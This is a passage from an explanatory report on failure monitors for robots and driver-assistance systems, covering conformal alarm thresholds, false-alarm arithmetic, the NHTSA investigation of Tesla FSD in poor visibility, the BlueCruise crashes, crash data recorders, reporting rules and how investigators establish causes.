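$$r^2 = \frac{(z_1 - z_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

With normally distributed errors of the assumed size, $r^2$ exceeds 9 by chance in only 0.27 per cent of comparisons. In the earlier example, where the camera puts a car at 50 metres and the lidar picks up spray at 20 metres, $r^2$ is about 100. A value this large shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor to distrust. The monitor detects nothing if fog hides the car from both sensors.

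The same idea works over time, so a car 40 metres ahead should not vanish a tenth of a second later. For a robot arm that plans its movements in chunks, a monitor can compare the overlapping parts of successive chunks, since a policy that keeps changing its plan is often failing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses this test and adds a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress on the task, because a policy can carry out the wrong plan consistently.

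### Choosing a threshold

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent would produce about 290 false alarms an hour in a monitor that makes 30 comparisons a second. Developers therefore need a principled way to choose the alarm threshold, and many now use conformal prediction, which sets it from recorded runs.

For a robot arm, developers record $n$ successful runs that they kept out of training and note the monitor's highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, they sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

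$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore at most 2 in 51, or 3.9 per cent. With fewer than 19 runs, $k$ is larger than $n$, and no finite threshold gives a 5 per cent guarantee.

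The calculation requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is, but it assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. Moving the robot to a darker room breaks this assumption, and many more than 5 per cent of successful runs may then set off the alarm. The guarantee therefore fails under the kind of shift that the monitor is supposed to detect.

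Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy it and still miss nearly every failure. Developers could limit missed failures instead by calibrating on failed runs, but they would need enough recorded failures, and future failures would have to resemble them. The 5 per cent is also an average, so the false-alarm rate could be 1 per cent by day and 20 per cent at night if about a fifth of the runs took place at night.

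### Detectors for robot arms

Two detectors published in 2025 take different approaches to the shortage of recorded failures. FAIL-Detect, presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), learns only from successful runs. At each moment, it reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to a single score, then applies a conformal threshold that varies over the course of the task. This helps because a score that is normal while the arm grasps an object may be a warning sign while the arm moves through empty space.

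Xu and colleagues tried several scores on simulated tasks, such as hanging up a tool, and on physical robots that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Scores learned by a network worked most consistently, especially one that estimates how likely an observation would be in a successful run. An unusual but successful run can still cause a false alarm, because the detector has no examples of failure.

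SAFE, by Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), is a failure detector trained on both successful and failed runs. It reads the internal features of a general-purpose robot policy and estimates how likely the current attempt is to fail. Gu and colleagues tested it with OpenVLA, π0 and a variant of π0, in simulation and on physical robots, including on tasks absent from its training data. A detector that works on new tasks is useful because a robot's owner cannot record dozens of failures at each one first. SAFE works on new tasks to the extent that a policy's features change in similar ways when different tasks go wrong.

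Both groups measured how early the alarm came and how often it was right. An alarm that counts as early in such a test may still come too late to prevent damage. Many manipulation tests count a run as failed when time runs out, so an alarm at the halfway point is early even if the arm dropped a cup ten seconds before.

The tests also contain far more failures than a commercial robot should have. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. If the arm fails in 20 of 100 runs, the detector gives 18 true alarms and 4 false ones. If developers improve the arm so that it fails only once in 1,000 runs, the same detector gives about 55 false alarms for every true one.

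### Why most alarms can be false

For a monitor that runs continuously, the problem is worse. Suppose it checks a camera once a second, catches 95 per cent of the seconds in which the image is degraded, and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. If one second in 10,000 is degraded, a million seconds of driving, or about 278 hours, gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
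| Degraded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 per cent) are true. The driver gets about 36 false alarms an hour and one true alarm roughly every three hours. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

One remedy is to require several alarms in a row before the monitor issues a warning. Degraded seconds usually come together, so the 1-in-10,000 rate might mean one 30-second spell of glare every 83 hours. Over those 83 hours, the monitor gives about 3,000 false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently, requiring three in a row would reduce false warnings to about 0.3 over the same period, and the monitor would still almost certainly catch the glare. Roughly three-quarters of its warnings would be true.

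But false alarms are rarely independent. A smudge on the lens or the shadow of a bridge can trigger them for several seconds. If the 3,000 false alarms came in 300 bursts of 10 seconds, every burst would pass the three-in-a-row rule, and the driver would get 300 false warnings for each real spell of glare. The rule also delays every true warning by at least two seconds.

### How early a warning must come

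Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary vehicle, the driver takes $t_r$ seconds to respond to a warning, and the car then brakes at a constant rate $a$. To stop in time, the warning must come at least

$$t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at its current speed. At 29 metres a second (65 mph), with braking at 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 2.1 seconds. A driver who is watching the road and responds in 1.5 seconds needs a warning 3.6 seconds ahead. One who takes 6 seconds to put down a phone, understand the situation and brake needs 8.1 seconds. The monitor's own delay comes on top of these times.

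If fog hides a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, a warning triggered by detecting the car comes about 2.1 seconds before the vehicle would reach it. Even a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds would hit the car at about 55 mph. A warning triggered by the fog could come much earlier, before there was anything to hit, so it is useful to monitor visibility as well as obstacles. The vehicle can also slow down without waiting for a person, and from 45 mph the same driver could stop within the 60 metres.

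When a monitor raises an alarm, a slow robot arm can usually stop, though it may drop what it is holding. A drone has to keep flying while it looks for a place to land. Driver-assistance systems depend on a person to respond, and two US investigations examine what happens when that person gets no useful warning.

### The Tesla investigation

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

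When the agency closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, its count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes it more specifically as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, so the investigation now centres on Tesla's run-time monitor.

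Tesla introduced that monitor, which NHTSA calls the "degradation detection system", when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It installed the monitor on existing and new cars through a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor in Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, with no detection or too little warning. In each of these further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception and the monitor failed together. This will happen if both depend on the same degraded images and the monitor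 cannot distinguish an empty road from one that the camera cannot resolve.

Tesla told NHTSA that its updated monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to no crash at all. Tesla was analyzing its own product, so it is striking that it found a possible effect in only a third of the crashes. Even that finding depends on how completely Tesla identified the relevant crashes, and NHTSA doubts that it found them all.

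NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the evaluation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not know then when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

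These documents contain observations and concerns, not a finding of a safety defect. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. The analysis can also end without a recall.

### The times that NHTSA asked for

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency divided a warning into stages and asked how long each stage takes when the system recognises poor visibility and hands control to the driver.

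| Start of the interval | End of the interval |
|---|---|
| The obstruction first comes into view | The system recognises poor visibility |
| The system recognises poor visibility | It decides to stay engaged or disengage |
| The system first detects poor visibility | It alerts the driver |
| The system alerts the driver | It disengages |
| The last visibility alert before a crash | The crash |

The last interval, which applies to each crash separately, shows how much time the driver had. The other intervals show how long each stage took. A slow first stage would point to the monitor's detection method, and a long gap between detection and alert would point to a threshold or a deliberate delay. NHTSA also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before the handover, and which conditions the monitor cannot recognise.

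Several of NHTSA's requests concern false alarms. The agency asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime is less annoying when most alerts are false, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it. Tesla's reason is not public. NHTSA also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more real cases.

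For two updates named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", Tesla has to supply the threshold and the counts of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases correctly left without an alarm. It must also state how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the data. That number is essential because if half the test clips were degraded, 99 per cent of the alarms from the monitor in the earlier calculation would be true, compared with under 1 per cent on the road.

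Tesla had already given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras and has asked for the messages and tests behind it. The title alone does not establish what Tesla knew. NHTSA also wants technical details of "direct photon-counting". Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that this method eliminates degradation from glare. Using less processed camera data might recover detail that image processing discards, but not detail lost to saturated pixels.

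Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The extension covers the data on individual crashes, including the time between the last alert and impact. Answers to the general questions about detection and alert times, the reasons for the quieter alert and the counts for the two updates remained due in August. Whether Tesla met either deadline is unconfirmed. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, still describes the case as an engineering analysis and reports no outcome.

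### The driver as the fallback

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, drove into stationary vehicles on US freeways. The first crash, in San Antonio on 24 February, killed the driver of a stopped Honda. The second, in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed the drivers of two stopped cars. In both cases, NTSB (2026) found no record of the driver or the system braking or steering just before impact. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

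The drivers were poor fallbacks for different reasons. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by a navigation system. The Philadelphia driver was speeding, intoxicated and using a phone. Investigators also suspect that the driver of the stopped Honda was impaired.

Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. It also pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. The system could still have a functional insufficiency, such as a design that relies on a driver who is no longer paying attention.

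The NTSB judged the driver monitor in Ford's BlueCruise ineffective. It failed to notice glances away from the road and could not distinguish drivers looking at the road from those looking at a phone held in their line of sight to the road, presumably because the eyes point in much the same direction. Gaze direction is also only a proxy for attention, since a driver can look straight ahead without noticing a stopped car.

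Tesla's cabin camera has similar limits. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, its driver monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact, so the crash is not yet evidence about the driving software or the driver monitor.

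Even an alert driver has little time when a system gives no warning. A car that normally brakes for stopped traffic at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared would start braking from 65 mph about 140 metres away. A driver who brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, must start by about 60 metres. The car covers the 80 metres between these points in less than 2.8 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice that the car is not slowing, decide that it is not going to, and press the brake. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver has just over a second to notice and decide.

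Good performance makes drivers less vigilant, an effect researchers call automation complacency. A driver who has watched the car stop correctly a thousand times has little reason to prepare for a failure. Marketing may add to this complacency. In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether a series of public statements matched the system's abilities, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Based on the reported circumstances, the agency says that drivers in the nine visibility crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene, but it has published no test of what those drivers believed.

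One response is to monitor drivers more strictly. The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction, but it also wants limits that work when the driver is not paying attention. It objected that Ford lets drivers using BlueCruise switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Where the limit is 65 mph, that allows 85 mph, at which a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs about 160 metres to stop, compared with 104 metres at the limit.

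Automatic slowing is also risky, since a car that brakes for a false alarm can be hit from behind. At 36 false alarms an hour, braking hard for each one would be intolerable. Easing off the accelerator when visibility is doubtful, and braking hard only on stronger evidence, would reduce this risk and give the driver more time. The argument here for this graded response is based only on road vehicles, and more on arithmetic than on trials. The two BlueCruise crashes show how human fallback can fail, but not how often attentive drivers prevent a crash, because investigators seldom examine successful interventions.

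## What robots record and what must be reported

How much investigators can establish depends largely on what data the robot stored and whether they can get it. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second because Uber's test car stored what its software detected, predicted and planned. For Avride's crashes, NHTSA has described only what it could see on video.

### What an investigator needs

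| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Could the sensors register the object at all? |
| Intermediate outputs | Did the software detect, classify and track it, and where did it expect it to go? |
| Chosen and rejected actions | Did the robot consider a safer action, and why did that action lose? |
| Software and model versions | Which code and which trained network were running? |
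| Operator messages | What did a driver or remote assistant know, and what did they tell the robot to do? |
| Synchronised clocks | In what order did all of this happen? |

Suppose a robotaxi hits a parked lorry. If the lorry is clear in the camera image but missing from the list of detected objects, the detector failed. If it is on the list, the investigator checks the predicted paths and then the planner's options. A planner that never generated braking as an option needs a different repair from one that scored it too low, so the investigator needs a record of the rejected actions as well as the chosen one.

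An end-to-end network may not produce a list of objects that can be stored. An investigator can still rerun the network on the recorded input, but needs the exact version that was running, because retraining changes its responses. For a diffusion policy, the log must also include the random starting numbers, or the rerun may produce a different movement.

Clock errors can make an effect appear before its cause in the logs. If a remote assistant's office clock runs two seconds ahead of the car's, an instruction sent one second before the car moved off will appear in the log one second after the movement, and the car will seem to have moved without permission.

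### How much data one minute produces

A camera with $p$ pixels and $b$ bytes per pixel that takes $f$ images a second produces $60pbf$ bytes a minute before compression. Ingenuity's navigation camera took 30 images a second. At 640 by 480 pixels and one byte per pixel, that is about 550 megabytes a minute. The helicopter's acceleration and rotation readings, at two bytes for each of three axes, add less than 2 megabytes a minute.

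Uber's test car had eleven cameras. If each took 30 two-megapixel images a second at one byte per pixel, they would produce about 40 gigabytes a minute, or 24 terabytes in a ten-hour day. A lidar that records a million points a second at 16 bytes each would add about 1 gigabyte a minute. The image sizes and frame rates are assumed, but any realistic values would give a large total. Video compression can greatly reduce it, but removes fine detail that a detector may need to find a distant pedestrian.

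Recorders therefore have to select what they save. They commonly store small quantities, such as speed, all the time and save bulky data only around a trigger, such as sudden deceleration. An insensitive trigger can miss a collision that barely slows the car, such as one with a pedestrian, while a sensitive trigger fills the memory with ordinary stops. OICA and CLEPA, the trade bodies for vehicle makers and European suppliers, object in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that a lorry must keep for several months. Frequent writing also wears out memory. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal to let heavy vehicles that make frequent stops hold some data in temporary memory until another trigger occurs or someone switches the vehicle off.

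### How the recorders compare

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores quantities such as speed, braking and throttle position just before a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) explains that the US rule of 2006 required 5 seconds of data at two readings a second. Research later found that 5 seconds often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections or before a car left the road. An amended rule requires 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings per quantity from about 10 to 200. Manufacturers must phase it in between September 2028 and September 2031, with later dates for some small producers. Both versions apply only to cars that have a recorder.

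This recorder shows how a car moved but not what its software perceived. In Tempe, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a 5-second recording would have started too late to cover that moment. A 20-second recording would have covered the whole approach, but not the software's changing classifications of the woman, which explain the car's behavior.

A data storage system for automated driving helps establish whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, requires the system to log events such as activation, deactivation and requests for the driver to take over. UN News (2026) reports that the rules adopted in June 2026 require this kind of storage in vehicles with an automated driving system. While preparing the rules, the working group on recorders agreed to make visual images mandatory, according to GlobalAutoRegs.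 Unlike a log of handovers, an image can help an investigator decide whether an object was in view.

Developers' own logs can contain far more. Uber's logs included each classification and predicted path, and Exponent used Cruise's logs to trace the pull-over to an impact that the system had located wrongly. But unless a rule applies, the developer decides what to log and how long to keep it. Outside investigators often depend on the developer whose product they are examining to help them read the data.

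Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017 as the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data passes only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each record can include sensor readings, camera images, sound, the robot's decision and a reason for it. It can also include the position commanded for each motor and the position the motor reached, which helps investigators distinguish a bad decision from a motor's failure to carry out a good one. The record includes the time from both the robot's clock and the recorder's, so an investigator can detect a difference between them.

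The draft makes every field in the operating record optional except housekeeping data such as times and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing any sensor readings. The "reason" field suits hand-written rules, but a learned policy may output only a movement. An explanation in words added by other software may not describe what caused the movement. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when full, so a robot that keeps working after an accident can erase the evidence.

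| Recorder | Content | Duration | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car event data recorder | Speed, braking, throttle | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | A crash threshold or an airbag |
| Data storage for automated driving | Handovers and other events, with images under the 2026 proposals | A running log, plus set periods around triggers | System events and detected collisions |
| Developer's log | Potentially everything in the software | The developer's choice | The developer's choice |
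| Ethical black box | Sensors, movements and decisions, mostly optional | Until newer records overwrite it | None, as it records continuously |

### What companies must report in the US

The main US requirement to report automated vehicle crashes is a Standing General Order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to manufacturers and operators on an attached list, including Avride and Ford. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

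A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched itself off a second before impact. The deadline for reporting a crash depends on its outcome.

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
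| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines run from when the company receives notice of the crash, even if that notice is a news report or customer complaint it has not verified. The order does not require reports of incidents without a crash, such as near misses, so Waymo would not have had to report a car that drove into a construction zone without hitting anything. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

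The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June and runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the main changes. The agency added the property-damage threshold, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, and dropped the monthly report for companies with nothing to report. Companies now update a five-day report only when they learn something materially new, rather than at fixed intervals.

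That last change reduces paperwork but removes a chance to correct an omission. Cruise, for example, did not mention the dragging in its written reports until the 30-day report. Under the current order, a company that knew everything on the first day would not be scheduled to file a second report. It would still have to report truthfully at the start, and the order includes an instruction to contact NHTSA about any errors the company discovers.

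Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and all or part of the narrative. NHTSA receives the full text but withholds those items from the public while its chief counsel considers the request.

### British, EU and UN rules

The UN adopted its regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is regulation number 185 and covers vehicles including passenger cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform after approval and report on this continuously, whereas the US order requires a report only after certain crashes.

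The approval process also depends on this monitoring. According to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the drafts relied more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. If vehicles store too little data, regulators lose some of the evidence they use in place of those tests.

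UN regulations bind only the countries that apply them. The EU and Britain take part in the UN system, while the US sets its own standards. The EU's General Safety Regulation has also required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require companies to collect and share safety information. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk, without assigning blame. The Act leaves many details to later regulations, and the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, Britain has less of a dedicated reporting system than the US.

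### Drones, delivery robots and humanoids

For other robots, the duty to report usually depends on where the robot works and whom it hurts. Under Part 107 of US aviation rules, the pilot of a small commercial drone must report an accident within 10 days if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The rule does not require the drone to record its perception or decisions.

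NHTSA's order covers motor vehicles made primarily for public roads. Its list includes Nuro and Clevon, which have developed driverless delivery vehicles for the road. The order appears not to cover a small robot that delivers food along the pavement. This distinction may matter more as companies build slow delivery vehicles for the road. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes one from Robomart that NHTSA is reviewing for an exemption.

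A humanoid robot in a US factory is covered by ordinary workplace rules. The employer must report a death within 8 hours and a hospital admission within 24, whichever machine was involved. Under consumer-product law, makers of home robots have a general duty to report dangerous defects. Neither duty requires the robot to store data.

General rules like these produce poor statistics. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) searched US workplace safety records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. A separate federal study counted 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015, so the search apparently missed more than half of those deaths. The high share of deaths among the 43 accidents suggests that most minor accidents never reached the database.

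Reporting works better for surgical robots. Between 2000 and 2013, US regulators collected 10,624 reports, including 8,061 about malfunctions, from more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about 6 reports per 1,000 procedures, though the rate of actual problems would be higher if some went unreported. Robots in public places often have no comparable reporting system. Winfield and colleagues learned only from the national press that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall.

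### How missing records limit findings

A duty to report crashes has little effect if the company never learns of them. The NTSB pointed out in March 2026 that no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during crashes, so manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply with NHTSA's order. It recommended requiring crash recording and automatic notification.

The problem is worst for privately owned cars with limited data connections to their makers. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data automatically and learns of 95, while the other relies on customers and learns of 30. The second looks about three times as safe only because it knows of fewer crashes. For this reason, NHTSA warns against treating the reports as representative. A company that receives a vague complaint must report it, but the order does not require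 it to investigate further.

Recordings do not help if the company cannot search them. If nobody has labelled a recording as foggy, a search for crashes in fog may miss it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have caused under-reporting for parts of the period it was investigating. The nine visibility crashes are therefore better evidence that a problem exists than of how often it occurs.

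Robotaxi companies usually have much better data on their own crashes, but the order does not require them to report mileage, so the public totals do not show crashes per mile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, while its fleet grew. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 2026 crashes. The damage threshold for reporting changed in June 2025, so the yearly totals do not count exactly the same kinds of crash.

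### Who should see the data

In two fatal crashes in October 2025, a Tesla had stopped on a busy US freeway before another vehicle hit it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes the public report on the Florida crash, which lists driver assistance as engaged and the car's speed as zero. Tesla had redacted the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved conditions. A reader cannot tell from the redacted report whether the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist or stopped because its driver was no longer responding.

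Withholding records makes outside checks difficult elsewhere too. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch approval file is also sealed. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same concern about what the public can learn from redacted federal records.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. It cites a Consumer Reports survey in which 89 per cent of Americans wanted companies to report such incidents to regulators. The survey question did not mention publication, so the result supports requiring companies to report but not necessarily making the reports public.

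Companies can reasonably protect details of how their software works, and a full narrative may contain some. They have a weaker case for withholding whether the robot was within its operational design domain, because a yes or no answer reveals little about the software and lets the public know whether the robot was somewhere it was approved to be.

Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing raw data. Even a simple car recorder shows how fast a person drove and whether they wore a seat belt. Cameras on robotaxis film passers-by, and those on household robots film the inside of homes. In comments to NHTSA, an engineering group also warned that strangers could copy or delete a car's crash data through its diagnostic port, and proposed locking the data with encrypted keys.

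The dispute over cost is mostly about hardware. Suppliers told NHTSA that longer recordings need more memory and larger capacitors, which provide power to save the data if a crash cuts the car's electricity. Safety advocates replied that the change needs only a little extra memory and minor software changes. NHTSA accepted the case for delay and estimated that the delay would save the industry $36 million to $90 million between 2027 and 2030. Even the higher figure is only about $1.50 a vehicle, given roughly 15 million new vehicles a year in the US.

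Most of these objections apply less to sharing logs with investigators than to releasing them to the public. An agency could receive the full log under confidentiality rules and publish a narrative without personal details or source code. Winfield and colleagues note that aviation may also limit the use of information from major accident investigations to safety purposes. Such a rule makes people more likely to speak openly, but it can keep evidence from injured people who want compensation.

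## How investigators establish the cause

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo published its account within a week, and the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations. All three can reach different conclusions from the same recordings because they are trying to answer different questions.

### Four kinds of investigation

Developers review a failure to find out what to repair. They have the full logs, the exact software and usually a simulator, so they can start within hours. Winfield and colleagues note that organisations such as airlines and hospitals run hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, many of them into near misses, and often finish them in days or weeks. Robot developers can also study collisions that were avoided. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts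 real collisions together with those that Waymo's simulations predicted would have happened if the car's operator had not taken over. But developers are judging their own products, and they usually decide how much of the results to publish.

**The NTSB** investigates what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence. It can subpoena records, and the company under investigation normally takes part and helps to explain its logs. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman writes that a detailed final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can only recommend changes, whether to the manufacturer, operators or regulators. Koopman lists several recommendations since 2015 for which the board rated the response of NHTSA or the Department of Transportation unacceptable.

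**NHTSA** investigates whether a product has a safety defect. It can demand documents and, if it finds a defect, order a recall, although most companies recall voluntarily. A recall does not require a full explanation of the failure. For example, Waymo left the cause blank in its report on the flooded road. The agency can also check whether a repair worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) describes one such check, the November 2026 investigation of Waymo's school-bus recall.

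A court decides who is legally responsible. In a US civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a defect or careless act more likely than not caused the harm. Courts can compel documents and testimony, but they decide only the disputes the parties bring. A settlement can end a case without a finding on the cause. US law bars the NTSB's final reports from evidence in civil suits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) proposes software for questioning an automated decision after a crash. An investigator could use it to ask, for instance, what a car would have done if another system had not sent it a report identifying a hidden pedestrian as a cyclist.

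### Seven methods

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline reconstruction | Logs, video, witness statements | The order of events | Order does not prove cause |
| Log replay | Recorded sensor data and software | What the software computes from that data | The recorded world cannot react |
| Component replacement | A scenario that can be rerun, and ground truth | How often the failure recurs with one stage corrected | The credit depends on the order of replacement |
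| Counterfactual simulation | A reconstructed scene and one change | The outcome after the change | It relies on a model of how others behave |
| Failure clustering | Recordings of many failures | Groups with suggested causes | The suggested causes may be wrong |
| Tracing to training data | A policy, its training data and scored attempts | A ranking of training examples | It is noisy when attempts are few |
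| CAST | Event records, documents, interviews | Weaknesses in how an organisation controls risk | It depends heavily on the analyst's judgement |

### Timelines and replay

Investigators start a timeline by putting every record on the same clock. The first error on the timeline may not have caused the failure. For example, a detector may briefly lose a roadside tree five seconds before a crash without contributing to the crash. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore looks for the module whose behaviour best explains the failure, even if another module behaved abnormally first. The cause may also lie in an earlier stage of the software than the one where the problem became visible. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that small failures in early stages often appear only in later ones.

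Some tools use only recorded data. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes one that ranks possible causes of failures in automated heavy vehicles without rerunning anything. This is useful when investigators can't recreate the scene, but a highly ranked hypothesis still needs testing. The paper also cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, which found that failures often involve several communicating components even when the repair changes only one file.

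Investigators can test a proposed cause by reasoning. In why-because analysis, which Winfield and colleagues recommend for robot accidents, investigators list what happened and what should have happened but did not. They then link these events and check each link by asking whether the later event would have occurred without the earlier one.

Developers can test some of these questions by log replay. If a robotaxi hit a lorry that its software had missed, they can feed the recorded images to a newer detector and see whether it finds the lorry. They cannot see what would have happened next, because the recorded images come from a car that did not brake. If the newer software braked at 6 metres per second squared, the car would be 3 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 12 metres behind after two.

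Even unchanged software may behave differently in a replay, because small timing differences can change which sensor message arrives first. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) tested a replay tool on simulated failures with known bugs or deliberately inserted faults. The tool always identified the faulty component but not always the exact faulty message, possibly because some of the vehicle's states in the original run never occurred in the replay. Investigators can reduce this problem by rerunning the scene many times and reporting how often the failure recurs.

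### Replacing one component's output

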